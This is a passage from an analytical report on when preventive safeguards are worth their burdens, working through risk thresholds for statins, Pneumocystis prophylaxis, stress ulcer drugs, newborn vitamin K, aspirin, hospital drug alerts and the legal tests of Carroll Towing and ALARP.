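In *Global variation of risk thresholds for initiating statins for primary prevention*, Yebyo, Zappacosta and colleagues (2020) used a far more detailed calculation and got much higher thresholds. They modelled people aged 40 to 75 in 186 countries, with and without ten years on a low or moderate dose of a statin. Besides diabetes, they counted muscle disease, liver and kidney problems, cataracts, bleeding strokes, cancer, nausea and headaches. They weighted each outcome by how strongly people in Switzerland and Ethiopia said they wanted to avoid it, and allowed for the chance that people would die of something else first.

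The median threshold across countries was between 14 and 18.5 percent for men, depending on age, and between 19 and 22 percent for women. It was as low as 13 percent for men in most African countries. It was between 25 and 36 percent on many Pacific islands, because diabetes is so common there that a small relative increase in diabetes risk adds many cases.

Thresholds also rose with age, since older people suffer more of the harms. But older people also have a much higher risk of heart attacks and strokes, so a 72-year-old can need a higher risk than a 42-year-old to justify a statin and still be much more likely to reach that threshold. This is consistent with the model that Nam reports, in which people aged 70 to 75 had by far the best ratio of benefit to harm, at almost 4.

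Yebyo and colleagues ran each calculation 100,000 times, varying the inputs within their statistical uncertainty. They set the threshold where statins did more good than harm in 60 percent of the runs. They chose 60 percent because benefits and harms would be equal on average at 50 percent, and they wanted people at the threshold to gain something worthwhile. That gain was equivalent to preventing 22 to 41 heart attacks per 10,000 people over ten years. Someone slightly below the threshold would therefore still benefit a little on average.

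Such a margin could be a fair allowance for the trouble of taking a tablet every day, which the list of harms mostly leaves out. But the 60 percent rule is a poor way to set the margin, because it makes the size depend on how precise the data are. With better data, the runs would agree more closely and the threshold would move towards the break-even point, even though taking the tablets would be just as much trouble.

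The rule explains only a small part of the gap between these thresholds and the American one. If a statin removes a fifth of the risk, it prevents 300 events per 10,000 people at a risk of 15 percent. If those events are on average as bad as a heart attack, subtracting the margin of 22 to 41 leaves harms equivalent to about 260 to 280 heart attacks. That is nearly three times what diabetes would contribute even at full weight.

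Much therefore depends on whether the other harms are real. Yebyo and colleagues included side effects even when the evidence for them wasn't statistically significant. For some side effects, they combined trials with observational studies, where people who take statins may differ from those who don't. Using only trials lowered the median thresholds to 11–15 percent for men and 15–18 percent for women. But trials can miss harms that take many years to appear, so excluding the observational studies isn't clearly right either. Even the lower thresholds are more than twice the American one. For someone with a risk of 8 percent, the American guideline recommends a drug that, on this model, would do slightly more harm than good.

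Thresholds can also depend on what a country can afford. The World Health Organization has recommended thresholds for statins of 20 percent in rich countries, 30 percent in middle-income countries and 40 percent in poor ones. Yebyo and colleagues believe these figures reflect only what health services can afford, since the balance of benefits and harms supports a lower threshold in most African countries than elsewhere. Cheap generic statins have weakened the case for setting the threshold so much higher in poorer countries.

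### Pneumocystis pneumonia

Pneumocystis pneumonia is a fungal lung infection that affects people with weakened immune systems, such as organ recipients and cancer patients. It kills 30 to 60 percent of patients without HIV who catch it, according to *Risk factors for adverse events associated with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole treatment for Pneumocystis pneumonia*. Doctors can prevent most cases with a cheap antibiotic combination, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

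Stern, Green and colleagues, in *Prophylaxis for Pneumocystis pneumonia*, a Cochrane review of trials in patients without HIV, found that 6.2 percent of patients in the control groups caught the infection. They calculated that treating 19 patients would prevent one infection, and advised doctors to consider the drug for patients at similar risk. Iriart, Le Bouar and colleagues (2015), in *Pneumocystis Pneumonia in Solid-Organ Transplant Recipients*, restate 6.2 percent as a threshold. They report that the drug reduces the risk by 85 percent (relative risk 0.15) and that 3.1 percent of adults had severe adverse events.

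The 6.2 percent is the average risk of people in the trials' control groups, not the result of weighing benefits against harms. It would have been lower if the trials had recruited healthier patients. At that risk, giving the drug to 1,000 adults prevents about 53 cases of pneumonia, while about 31 people have a severe reaction. For 6.2 percent to be the break-even point, a severe reaction would have to be 1.7 times as bad as a case of this often fatal pneumonia.

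Counting a severe reaction and a case of pneumonia as equally bad gives a threshold of 0.031 / 0.85, or 3.6 percent, which is still hard to defend. *Pneumocystis jirovecii pneumonia in non-HIV patients*, which argues for using the drug more widely, describes the 3.1 percent as cases where doctors had to stop the drug, mainly because white blood cell counts fell. Blood counts usually recover once the drug is stopped. If the pneumonia kills 40 percent of those who catch it, and a patient would accept 20 severe reactions to avoid one death, then one case of pneumonia is at least as bad as eight severe reactions, and the threshold is below 0.5 percent.

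| How bad a severe reaction is, compared with the pneumonia | Use the drug if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times as bad | 6.2% |
| Equally bad | 3.6% |
| Half as bad | 1.8% |
| A tenth as bad | 0.36% |
| A twentieth as bad | 0.18% |

Doubts about how well the drug works change the threshold much less. *Efficacy and safety of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for the prevention of pneumocystis pneumonia* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) pooled trials with observational studies, some of which compared the drug with other preventive drugs. The result implies that the drug removes roughly 73 percent of the risk, which would raise the equal-weight threshold only from 3.6 to 4.2 percent. The paper found no statistically significant difference in deaths, but its data were compatible with effects ranging from a 79 percent reduction in the odds of dying to a 37 percent increase.

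The figure for side effects is weaker because 3.1 percent is the share of patients on the drug who had a severe event, whereas the formula requires the increase over patients not taking it. Stern and colleagues found no significant difference in adverse events between the drug and a placebo or no treatment, but those trials had only 470 patients and could have been too small to detect one. If some of the severe events would have happened without the drug, the thresholds in the table are too high.

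However, the table omits milder reactions. In *Low-dose trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for prophylaxis of Pneumocystis jirovecii pneumonia in HIV-uninfected patients*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which 39 to 59 percent of patients had an adverse event, such as a fever, a rash or abnormal blood tests. If half of all patients have a mild reaction 1/200 as bad as the pneumonia, the threshold rises by 0.3 percentage points, almost as much as the severe reactions add when each is a tenth as bad as the pneumonia.

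A smaller dose might reduce both kinds of burden. Huang and colleagues found that it cut the odds of an adverse event by about two thirds, which would lower the threshold considerably if the smaller dose protected patients equally well. There is little evidence that it does, because the studies comparing the two doses recorded only three cases of pneumonia in total.

Iriart and colleagues report that, across studies, 6.5 to 43 percent of lung recipients caught the pneumonia without the drug, compared with 0.6 to 14 percent of kidney recipients. A lung recipient should take the drug under any threshold in the table. For a kidney recipient with a risk of 1 percent, the decision depends on how bad a severe reaction is. Doctors need to base the decision on the risk without the drug. Recent studies found a rate of only 0.3 to 2.6 percent among organ recipients, probably in part because so many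 now take the drug. If a hospital stopped prescribing it because the infection had become rare, the infection could return.

### Bleeding in intensive care

Severe illness can damage the stomach lining, and a few patients in intensive care bleed as a result. Giving patients acid-reducing drugs such as pantoprazole became routine. The *BMJ* guideline *Gastrointestinal bleeding prophylaxis for critically ill patients* (Ye, Reintam Blaser and colleagues, 2020) recommended these drugs for patients whose risk of clinically important bleeding is above 4 percent and advised against them for everyone else. Both recommendations were weak, a grade guideline panels use when well-informed patients might reasonably choose differently.

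The largest placebo-controlled trial at the time was SUP-ICU, which had 3,298 patients. *Stress Ulcer Prophylaxis in Critical Care* (Sole, 2026) reports that pantoprazole reduced the risk of bleeding by 42 percent, or 1.7 percentage points, for a number needed to treat of 59. The risk without the drug was therefore about 4 percent (1.7 / 0.42). The guideline's threshold matches this average risk, just as the 6.2 percent for Pneumocystis matches the average risk in a trial, though this doesn't prove that the panel took its number from SUP-ICU.

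At a 4 percent risk of bleeding, giving the drug to 1,000 patients prevents 17 bleeds. If 4 percent is the break-even point, the burden of treating 1,000 patients must be as bad as 17 bleeds. The main worries have been pneumonia and a bowel infection, *Clostridium difficile*, but Sole reports that studies have not consistently found an increase in either. The threshold therefore makes sense only if the drug does harm that researchers have yet to demonstrate, which is possible. If pneumonia is as bad as a bleed, 17 extra cases per 1,000 patients would cancel the benefit, and a trial the size of SUP-ICU could easily miss an increase that small.

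The benefit was larger in REVISE, a 2024 trial of pantoprazole against a placebo in patients on ventilators. The drug lowered the risk of important bleeding by 2.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 3.3), so the number needed to treat was 40. According to Sole, about 2 to 5 percent of critically ill adults now have such a bleed. If the REVISE patients' risk without the drug was in that range, the drug at least halved it. If the burden is still 17 bleeds per 1,000 patients, the threshold would then be at most 3.4 percent.

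A threshold for absolute risk reduction would not need this correction, because 25 bleeds prevented per 1,000 is more than 17 whatever the starting risk. Some heart specialists favour this approach for statins. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* (Petroaie, Cosovanu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects patients by their expected absolute risk reduction. Some lower-risk people identified this way would gain at least as much from a statin as others at higher risk.

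Neither trial found that the drug saved lives. In REVISE, the relative risk of death was 0.94, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.04. This is only weak evidence that bleeding is harmless. If 300 of 1,000 patients would die without the drug, and one in five of the bleeds it prevents would have been fatal, then preventing 25 bleeds would save five lives. The relative risk of death would fall only to 0.98, a change far too small for the trial to detect. But the result makes it hard to argue that a bleed is nearly as bad as a death, which limits how low the threshold can go.

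*Prevention of Stress-Related Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Critically Ill Adults* (2024), the current American guideline from the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists and the Society of Critical Care Medicine, recommends preventive drugs for high-risk patients and advises against giving them to everyone, according to Sole. Its recommendations are conditional, partly because no good model turns a patient's combination of problems into a percentage risk of bleeding. Doctors instead look for warning signs such as more than 48 hours on a ventilator, poor blood clotting or shock. A patient with none of these often has a risk below 1 percent and so clearly doesn't need the drugs.

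A patient's position relative to the threshold can also change within days. In small trials of patients fed early through a tube, bleeding was rare and the drugs brought no significant further benefit, as the formula predicts when one safeguard has already removed much of the risk. The risk also falls as patients recover, so Sole advises staff to reassess it daily and stop the drug once the danger has passed, but some patients are still taking it after they leave hospital.

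### Two thresholds with a choice between them

Weak recommendations on both sides of a single threshold imply that the right choice depends on the patient. Quanstrum and Hayward proposed building this into the guideline by setting two thresholds and leaving the decision to patients who fall between them.

For Pneumocystis, suppose reasonable people think a severe reaction to the drug is anywhere from a twentieth to half as bad as the pneumonia. The lower threshold is then about 0.2 percent and the upper one 1.8 percent. Doctors would recommend the drug to almost any lung transplant recipient. They would tell a kidney transplant recipient with a 1 percent risk that the drug prevents about 8 or 9 cases of pneumonia per 1,000 people while up to 31 have a severe reaction, and let the patient choose. The published threshold of 6.2 percent is more than three times the upper threshold, so doctors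 who followed it would withhold the drug from people who should take it on any reasonable view.

Under the 2026 guideline, doctors can use a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries to decide whether to prescribe a statin to someone at borderline or intermediate risk. Among people at borderline risk in the study by Murphy and colleagues, 2.4 percent of those with no calcium had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, compared with 8.4 percent of those with a lot of it. Because the scan can move a person's estimated risk above or below 5 percent, it helps someone who is unsure of her risk, but not someone who knows that her risk is 6 percent and is unsure whether avoiding a small chance of a heart attack is worth years of tablets.

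Yebyo and colleagues also have a middle zone, where the benefits of statins outweigh the harms in 40 to 60 percent of the model's runs. This zone reflects uncertainty about the evidence, which more research would reduce, rather than disagreement about how bad diabetes is. The model uses average preferences, so someone who dreads diabetes far more than most people do needs a higher threshold than the model gives, even if every input is correct.

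The proposal works best when the zone is fairly narrow and doctors have time to ask. If reasonable values produce thresholds that differ twentyfold, as they did for the blood thinner discussed earlier, most patients may fall in the zone and the guideline will be of little use to them. Doctors also can't ask many intensive care patients, who are sedated and on ventilators. Families or doctors have to guess what these patients would want, and staff still need a default when nobody has discussed it.

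## What do side effects cost when almost everyone who bears them gains nothing?

Newborn babies can't say what they would prefer, so parents and hospitals decide for them. One of the first decisions is whether to inject vitamin K, which the liver needs to make several of the proteins that clot blood. Babies are born with very little of it, and breast milk supplies little more. Without the injection, a few babies bleed, sometimes into the brain. The American Academy of Pediatrics has recommended the injection for every newborn since 1961, although nearly all would have been fine without it.

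### Vitamin K for newborns

Doctors call this bleeding early if it happens in the first 24 hours, classical if it happens in the rest of the first week, and late if it happens after that, mostly between two weeks and six months. *Late Vitamin K Deficiency Bleeding in Infants Whose Parents Declined Vitamin K* (Warren, Miller and colleagues, 2013) reports that early and classical bleeding affect 0.25 to 1.7 percent of babies who don't have the injection, and late bleeding affects 4.4 to 7.2 in 100,000. Late bleeding is about 81 times as likely without the injection as with it, so the injection prevents nearly all late bleeds. Preventing one takes about 14,000 to 23,000 injections.

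Late bleeding is by far the most dangerous kind. *Vitamin K Deficiency Bleeding in Infancy* (Araki and Shirahata, 2020) reports Japanese surveys of 427 babies who had it without any underlying illness, of whom 14.5 percent died and 40 percent survived with severe brain damage. Classical bleeding is usually in the gut, and most babies recover, but it is so much more common that it makes up most of any count of bleeds. In a trial described in *Vitamin K Prophylaxis in Newborns* (Mirone, Mannino and colleagues, 2026), an older form of the vitamin cut moderate and severe bleeding soon after birth by 81 percent, preventing one such bleed for every 74 babies treated.

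| Harm prevented | Injections needed to prevent one |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe bleeding soon after birth | 74 |
| Late bleeding | 14,000 to 23,000 |
| Death from late bleeding, if one case in five is fatal | 70,000 to 114,000 |

The rates behind the last two rows come from places where late bleeding is rare. Araki and Shirahata give a rate of 72 per 100,000 for Thailand between 1981 and 1995. At that rate, 1,400 injections would prevent one late bleed.

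The relative figure is easy to misuse. WXXI News' *Doctors struggle to save babies after parents refuse vitamin K* (2026) reports that fewer than 1 in 100,000 babies who have the injection develop the most serious bleeding, and that babies who don't have it are 81 times more likely to. Both statements are correct, but a reader who multiplies the two figures gets a rate of 81 per 100,000 for babies who don't have the injection, more than ten times the rate that Warren and colleagues give. The result is too high because "fewer than 1" is an upper limit, and the true rate after an injection is closer to 0.1 per 100,000.

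### The cancer scare

*Factors associated with childhood cancer in a national cohort study* (Golding, 1990) reported a link between vitamin K at birth and childhood cancer. Golding said that the link fitted no prior hypothesis and called for a test in another group of children. Her team ran that test in Bristol and published the result in 1992. *Vitamin K and childhood cancer* (Roman, Fear and colleagues, 2002) reports that children injected with vitamin K in the Bristol study were almost three times as likely to develop leukaemia as children who took it by mouth or not at all.

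Hospitals in several countries began giving the vitamin by mouth instead. A single oral dose prevents classical bleeding as well as the injection does, but it leaves the risk of late bleeding about the same as with no vitamin K at all. *Increasing the dose of oral vitamin K prophylaxis* (Löwensteyn, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) puts that risk at roughly 4 to 7 per 100,000, compared with less than 0.2 after an injection. For every million babies who switched from the injection to a single oral dose, about 40 to 70 more would have a late bleed, and 8 to 14 of them would die if one in five of these bleeds were fatal. Some countries used repeated doses, which protect better. Araki and Shirahata report that under mainly oral programmes, late bleeding affected 1.6 in 100,000 babies in Britain and 1.9 in Japan, but 6.4 in Switzerland and 5.1 in Sweden.

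Researchers then spent a decade trying to confirm the link with cancer. Roman and colleagues pooled six British and German studies, including the one from Bristol, with 2,431 children who had cancer and 6,338 who didn't. Many hospital records didn't show whether a baby had received vitamin K. When the researchers counted those babies as not having had it, the odds of leukaemia were 1.09 times as high with the injection as without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.28). When they instead guessed from each hospital's policy and the baby's health at birth, the figure was 1.21 (1.02 to 1.44), which is statistically significant. Staff didn't always follow hospital policy, so the guesses could easily be wrong.

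The Bristol data were especially sensitive to this choice. The odds ratio there was 1.74 and not significant with written records alone, but 2.57 and significant when guesses were included. The Bristol data also shouldn't count towards confirming an idea that came partly from them. Without Bristol, the pooled figures were 1.06 and 1.16, neither significant.

*Vitamin K and childhood cancer* (Fear, Roman and colleagues, 2003) reported a later national British study that included 2,530 children with cancer, 1,174 of whom had leukaemia. It found records of the injection for 39 percent of the children with cancer and 42 percent of those without, and no association between the injection and cancer. Mirone and colleagues write that research has "conclusively rejected" the link. Roman and colleagues were more careful, concluding that they had no convincing evidence of a link but could not entirely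 rule out small effects, which matter for a safeguard against such a rare harm.

### How small a side effect would cancel the benefit?

After 1992, the practical choice was between the injection and an oral dose. Since both prevent classical bleeding, the injection's advantage over a single oral dose is the 4.4 to 7.2 late bleeds it prevents per 100,000 babies. Suppose 50 children in 100,000 develop leukaemia before the age of 15, which is roughly the rate in rich countries. If leukaemia and a late bleed are equally bad, the injection loses its advantage once it causes 4.4 to 7.2 extra cases of leukaemia per 100,000, an increase of only 9 to 14 percent.

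| Size of the suspected effect | Extra leukaemia cases per 100,000 injections |
|---|---|
| Risk almost triples (Bristol, 1992) | Almost 100 |
| 28% increase (upper limit of the pooled estimate) | 14 |
| 9% increase (pooled estimate) | 4.5 |
| 6% increase (pooled estimate without Bristol) | 3 |

The pooled studies therefore ruled out an effect like the Bristol result, but they did not rule out one large enough to cancel the advantage. Even their central estimate is close to the break-even point.

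A larger study could in principle settle the matter. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent increase in leukaemia, researchers would have to follow about 3.3 million children who had the injection, and as many who didn't, for fifteen years. Comparing children who already have leukaemia with children who don't would require far fewer children, about 7,000 in each group if about 42 percent of healthy children had the injection, as in the study by Fear and colleagues. That is still six times as many leukaemia cases as Fear and colleagues had, and they found no record of whether almost a quarter of the children had the injection.

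A side effect is much easier to rule out if it hardly ever happens for any other reason. When nobody in a group of n people has a particular reaction, the true rate is very probably below 3 in n. So if 68,000 babies have the injection and none goes into shock, the rate of shock is very probably below 1 in 23,000. Mirone and colleagues list bruising, abscesses and a few reported cases of severe allergic shock, and note that there are few reports despite many years of routine use. A slight increase in a disease that some children get anyway can still go undetected.

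Doctors don't have to wait for the enormous study, because they can weight a suspected side effect by the chance that it is real. In 1992, the Bristol result implied almost 100 extra cases of leukaemia per 100,000. Switching to oral doses was a reasonable reaction to the evidence at the time. A doctor who thought the result had even a 1 in 14 chance of being right should have switched, because the expected number of extra leukaemias would have been about as high as the number of late bleeds prevented.

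After the later studies, there was no longer good reason to prefer a single oral dose to the injection. A 28 percent increase is about the largest the pooled data allow, and it would cause 14 extra cases. The injection would be worse than a single oral dose only if the chance of an effect that large were at least 31 percent, and a smaller effect would have to be even more likely. Nothing in the data supports a chance that high, and nobody had a reason to suspect vitamin K before the first association appeared.

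### Oral doses and refusals

Repeated oral doses make the comparison closer, since they also prevent much of the late bleeding. Until February 2011, breastfed babies in the Netherlands received 25 micrograms a day for three months after a first dose at birth. The Dutch authorities then raised the daily dose to 150 micrograms. Löwensteyn and colleagues searched the records of all eight Dutch children's intensive care units and found that late bleeding into the brain fell from 3.1 to 1.2 per 100,000 births. They compared two periods rather than running a trial, and the rates are based on 18 cases before the change and 10 after it.

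Most of the babies who bled despite the drops had poor bile flow, often from an undiagnosed liver disease. The gut needs bile to absorb vitamin K, so oral vitamin K works worst in the babies who most need it. Mirone and colleagues cite a comparison of breastfed babies born with blocked bile ducts, in which 82 percent of those on either Dutch oral dose bled, compared with 1 of the 25 who had an injection.

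Switzerland gives newborns three larger oral doses of vitamin K, at four hours, four days and four weeks. In *Oral neonatal vitamin K deficiency bleeding prophylaxis in Switzerland (2018–2024)*, Laubscher, Schubiger and Rizzi (2026) counted nine late bleeds in 505,708 births, or 1.78 per 100,000. A similar survey from 2005 to 2011 had found five in 458,184, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Parents had refused the recommended doses in six of the nine recent cases, and the other three babies had poor bile flow.

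Excluding babies whose parents refused vitamin K, the Swiss rate is 0.59 per 100,000. Switching to injections might lower that to 0.2, preventing about one late bleed for every 250,000 babies. Laubscher and colleagues worry that more parents would then refuse vitamin K. Without it, a baby's risk is 4.4 to 7.2 per 100,000, so the switch would do more harm than good if it led more than roughly 6 to 9 percent of the parents who would have accepted drops to refuse vitamin K. This range is rough because the rate of 0.59 comes from only three cases, but it shows that a slightly weaker safeguard can protect more babies if fewer parents refuse it.

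A hospital can also offer both the injection and oral doses of vitamin K. *Belgian Consensus Recommendations to Prevent Vitamin K Deficiency Bleeding* (Fiesack, Smits and colleagues, 2021) recommends the injection first. For breastfed babies whose parents refuse it, the paper recommends an oral dose at birth and then one a week for three months. At the time, 29 of the 54 maternity wards that answered a survey in Flanders used injections and 25 used oral doses. Parents may forget some doses, but most of a course is much better for a baby than no vitamin K.

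In the United States, the share of infants who didn't receive the vitamin K injection rose from 3.1 percent in 2017 to 6.8 percent in 2025, according to a study of 5.2 million infants' records by Kristan Scott and colleagues, reported in Scripps News' *Study links missed vitamin K shots in newborns to higher bleeding risk*. Truveta, a company that analyses American health records, has lower figures for 2025, at 4 to 5 percent, but found that 8.1 percent of babies born in June 2026 had no record of the injection. A missing record doesn't always mean that the parents refused, though refusal probably explains most of the increase.

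In Scott and colleagues' data, 288 in 10,000 babies who didn't have the vitamin K injection had some kind of bleeding in their first six months, compared with 185.9 in 10,000 who did. The Straits Times' *More babies in US are dying after parents refuse vitamin K shots* reports one bleed for every 114 babies who go without. This must mean one *extra* bleed, because it is close to the raw difference between the groups, one in 98, while the total among babies without the injection is one in 35.

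The relative risk of any bleeding in these data is only about 1.5, and of bleeding in the brain about 2.4. Maine AAP's *Infants who did not receive intramuscular vitamin K administration at birth* (2026) gives similar Swedish figures from more than 2 million births, with the odds of any bleeding 1.52 times as high without the injection and the odds of bleeding in the brain 2.91 times as high. These figures don't contradict the 81, because most bleeding in infants has causes that vitamin K can't prevent, and including it lowers the ratio without changing the number of bleeds that the injection prevents. Both studies are observational, so babies who go without the injection may differ in other ways.

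A second American study, led by Elizabeth Wolf, counted only diagnoses of vitamin K deficiency bleeding. HealthDay's *Dangerous Newborn Bleeding Nearly Double As More Parents Skip Vitamin K Shot* (2026) reports 189 cases in 2017, 903 in 2024 and 1,764 in 2025. The rate rose by 347 percent to 107.4 per 100,000, according to PhillyVoice's *Far fewer babies are getting vitamin K shots at birth* (2026).

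Refusals alone probably can't explain so large an increase. In the same study, the share of babies who didn't get the injection rose 2.5-fold, from about 2 to 5 percent, while the rate of diagnoses rose 4.5-fold. If every baby diagnosed in 2025 had gone without the injection, 2.1 percent of babies without it would have bled, more than the highest older estimate for early and classical bleeding. Doctors may have become quicker to make the diagnosis. Scripps News reports that recorded bleeding also rose among babies who had the injection, for reasons Scott and colleagues could not identify.

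The cancer scare was still influencing parents two decades after it began. In 2013, doctors at one Nashville hospital treated four babies for late bleeding, three of whom had bleeding in the brain. The state had recorded no confirmed cases among 493,259 births in the previous six years. Warren and colleagues found that all four sets of parents had declined the injection, for reasons that included worries about leukaemia and "toxins" and a belief that it was unnecessary. None of them had fully understood the risk of late bleeding, and most learned of it only when their baby bled. Wolf and her colleagues suggest that the injection may be "a victim of its own success", because few families have ever seen the bleeding it prevents.

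### Aspirin for people without heart disease

The feared side effect of vitamin K was probably never real, but aspirin has a real one. The drug makes blood less likely to clot, which prevents some heart attacks and strokes but also causes some serious bleeding. Doctors long recommended a small daily dose to many people who had never had heart disease. Large trials published in 2018 found little or no net benefit for such people, and guidelines have since restricted its use in this group. Aspirin is still standard for most people who have already had a heart attack, because their risk of another is much higher.

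As with the heart-rhythm drugs described earlier, aspirin's benefit grows with a person's risk, while much of its harm does not. Suppose, using invented figures, that aspirin prevents a tenth of heart attacks and strokes and causes 6 serious bleeds per 1,000 people over ten years. It would then prevent 20 heart attacks and strokes among 1,000 people with a 20 percent risk, but only 4 among 1,000 people with a 4 percent risk. If a serious bleed is as bad as a heart attack or stroke, the benefit exceeds the harm only for people whose risk is above 6 percent.

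A treatment can also drop below its threshold because patients' underlying risk has fallen. If fewer people smoke and more take statins and blood pressure tablets, a person's risk may fall from 8 percent to 5 percent. In the example, aspirin used to prevent 8 events per 1,000 people and now prevents 5, but it still causes 6 bleeds. A recommendation based on the earlier trials would now be harmful, even though those trials were correct. Guideline panels therefore need to recheck old safeguards whenever newer ones have lowered the risk.

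A small error in the estimated side effects of vitamin K would leave nearly all of its benefit intact, unless the error concerned something as serious as leukaemia. Aspirin's benefit and harm are of similar size in healthy people, so an error of a few bleeds per 1,000 can reverse the recommendation. Trials could settle the question for aspirin because a trial with tens of thousands of people can detect a difference of a few events per 1,000, though not a few per 100,000.

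### The nuisance of a daily pill

An injection at birth takes seconds, but a preventive drug may require a tablet every day for decades. Researchers measure this burden by asking people how much of their life they would give up to avoid taking a daily pill with no side effects. Many say none, but a few would give up a surprisingly large amount.

Even a mild dislike of taking a tablet can cancel much of its benefit. A tablet that removes a fifth of a 5 percent ten-year risk of a heart attack prevents one heart attack for every 100 people who take it. If a heart attack takes away 1,800 days of healthy life, or about five years, the tablet gains each person 18 days on average. For someone who would give up one day a year, or about four minutes a day, to avoid taking it, the dislike cancels 10 of those 18 days over the ten years. Someone who would give up two days a year would be better off without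 the tablet, because 20 days is more than the 18 it gains them.

Averaging how much people mind the tablet can lead to a bad policy. Suppose eight people in ten don't mind it, and the other two would each give up ten days a year to avoid it. The average is two days a year, or 20 days over ten years, which is more than the 18 days the tablet gains. On that calculation nobody should take it, yet eight in ten would gain the full 18 days and the other two can decline. So a doctor should ask patients how much they mind the tablet before applying an average.

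The answer may also depend on what else she takes. If she already takes five tablets every morning, she may hardly notice a sixth. Or the sixth may make her lose track and miss doses of the others, and she would then lose some of the protection they were giving her.

### Warnings that compete for attention

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software checks it against the patient's allergies and other drugs, and shows an alert if it finds a possible danger. Doctors override most of these alerts. Many overrides are correct, because the doctor already knows about the danger or has a good reason to accept it. But people who dismiss warnings all day also start to dismiss the important ones, a side effect called alert fatigue.

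If a new type of alert appears twice a day and takes ten seconds to read and dismiss, each doctor loses 20 seconds a day, and no committee would reject a safety measure over that. After 25 such decisions, each doctor sees 50 alerts and loses more than eight minutes a day. In a hospital with 200 doctors, that adds up to about 28 hours every day. Each decision may have looked sensible because the committee considered one alert as if there were no others.

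The lost attention can matter more than the lost time. Suppose a hospital's alerts correctly warn of 100 serious errors a year, and doctors act on 60 percent of those warnings, which prevents 60 errors. The hospital then adds alerts that correctly warn of another 5 errors, but the extra interruptions reduce the 60 percent to 57 percent. The new alerts prevent about 2.9 errors, while doctors miss 3 that the old alerts would have prevented, so the hospital prevents slightly fewer errors than before.

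So the formula needs another term when safeguards share the same people's attention. If a is the expected harm that an added safeguard lets through by weakening the others, the safeguard is worth adding when

p × r × S > c + a

Here p is the risk that remains with the existing safeguards in place, and c is the burden added to what people already bear from those safeguards. We should judge each added safeguard by its marginal benefit and by how it affects attention to the others. The effect on attention is the hardest to estimate, and a trial of the new safeguard will miss it if the researchers record only the harm it targets. A hospital that tests a new alert should therefore also measure how often doctors act on the old ones.

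Trust, like attention, can run out. HealthDay reports that some parents mistake vitamin K for a vaccine, and WXXI News links the rise in refusals partly to the anti-vaccine movement. At the Michigan hospital WXXI News describes, doctors have stopped refusals of vitamin K from rising, but refusals of the hepatitis B vaccine continue to rise. If parents accept or refuse newborn care as a package, adding one more injection could mean that fewer babies get the others.

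The test also applies to safeguards already in use. Suppose the hospital switches off the alerts that doctors almost always override, and doctors then act on 65 percent of the important alerts that remain. The hospital gives up the chance to prevent 5 of the original 100 errors, but it now prevents about 62 errors a year instead of 60, with fewer alerts.

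## How do regulators and courts weigh the cost of a safeguard against a rare disaster?

A hospital has its own reasons to care about both the interruptions an alert causes and the errors it is meant to prevent, but a factory owner would be paying for a safety valve that mostly protects workers and neighbours. Courts and regulators therefore have to decide how much one person must spend to protect others. An American court and an English court ruled on this within two years of each other, and the English court set the stricter standard.

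### The barge and the mine

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit had to decide whether a barge's owner shared the blame for its sinking. In January 1944, a tug's crew in New York Harbor adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges, and six of them broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee, the man employed to look after it, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

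Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable when

B < P × L

This is the rule c < p × r × S in different notation, for a precaution that removes all of the risk (r = 1). If a precaution removes only part of the risk, P × L must be the expected harm it would prevent. Hand treated the *Anna C* that way. He found that a bargee aboard would have prevented the sinking but not the collision, because the tug's crew would have ignored any protest about the lines. The owner could therefore recover all of the collision damage but only two thirds of the loss from the sinking.

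Hand applied his formula without numbers. He said the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbour, and he counted the bargee's loss of freedom as part of the burden, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and did not decide whether someone had to be aboard at night.

In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the English Court of Appeal considered whether it was "reasonably practicable" to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith, whom the Health and Safety Executive quotes in its guidance for inspectors, weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it. Under his test, the mine's owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. An owner must therefore act even if the costs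 slightly exceed the benefits, or if the owner can't prove what the costs and benefits are.

British safety law now applies this test widely, usually under the name "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The duty exists before anyone is hurt, and according to ONR, a reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm is enough to create it. Neither regulator excuses owners from a measure because they cannot afford it.

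The British calculation defines cost more narrowly than this report has defined burden so far. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* counts only what the owner pays. If a measure closed a public footpath for a year, the calculation would leave out the walkers' inconvenience and could understate the measure's total burden.

### How large is a gross disproportion?

The checklist expresses gross disproportion as a number. The owner divides the cost of a measure by its benefits, and may leave the measure out only if the answer is larger than a "disproportion factor", D. The threshold then becomes

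c / (D × r × S)

With a factor of 10, the safeguard that was worth using at a risk of 1 in 8,000 becomes compulsory at 1 in 80,000.

HSE says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on the value of D and that HSE itself has no formula for it, so its inspectors rely on rules of thumb. For the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. For chemical plants and similar sites, the HSE document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* uses a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, where the risk is very low, and at least 10 where it is almost too high to allow. Inspectors use their judgement between those levels.

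HSE bases the rising factor on a remark by another judge in *Edwards*, Lord Justice Tucker, that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. The remark needs some defence, because a higher risk already increases the calculated benefit of any measure that removes a fixed share of it. Suppose a machine guard cuts a worker's annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the guard has the same value whether the worker's risk started at 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 50,000. Under the rising factor, the employer must be prepared to pay more for the guard if the risk started at 1 in 2,000.

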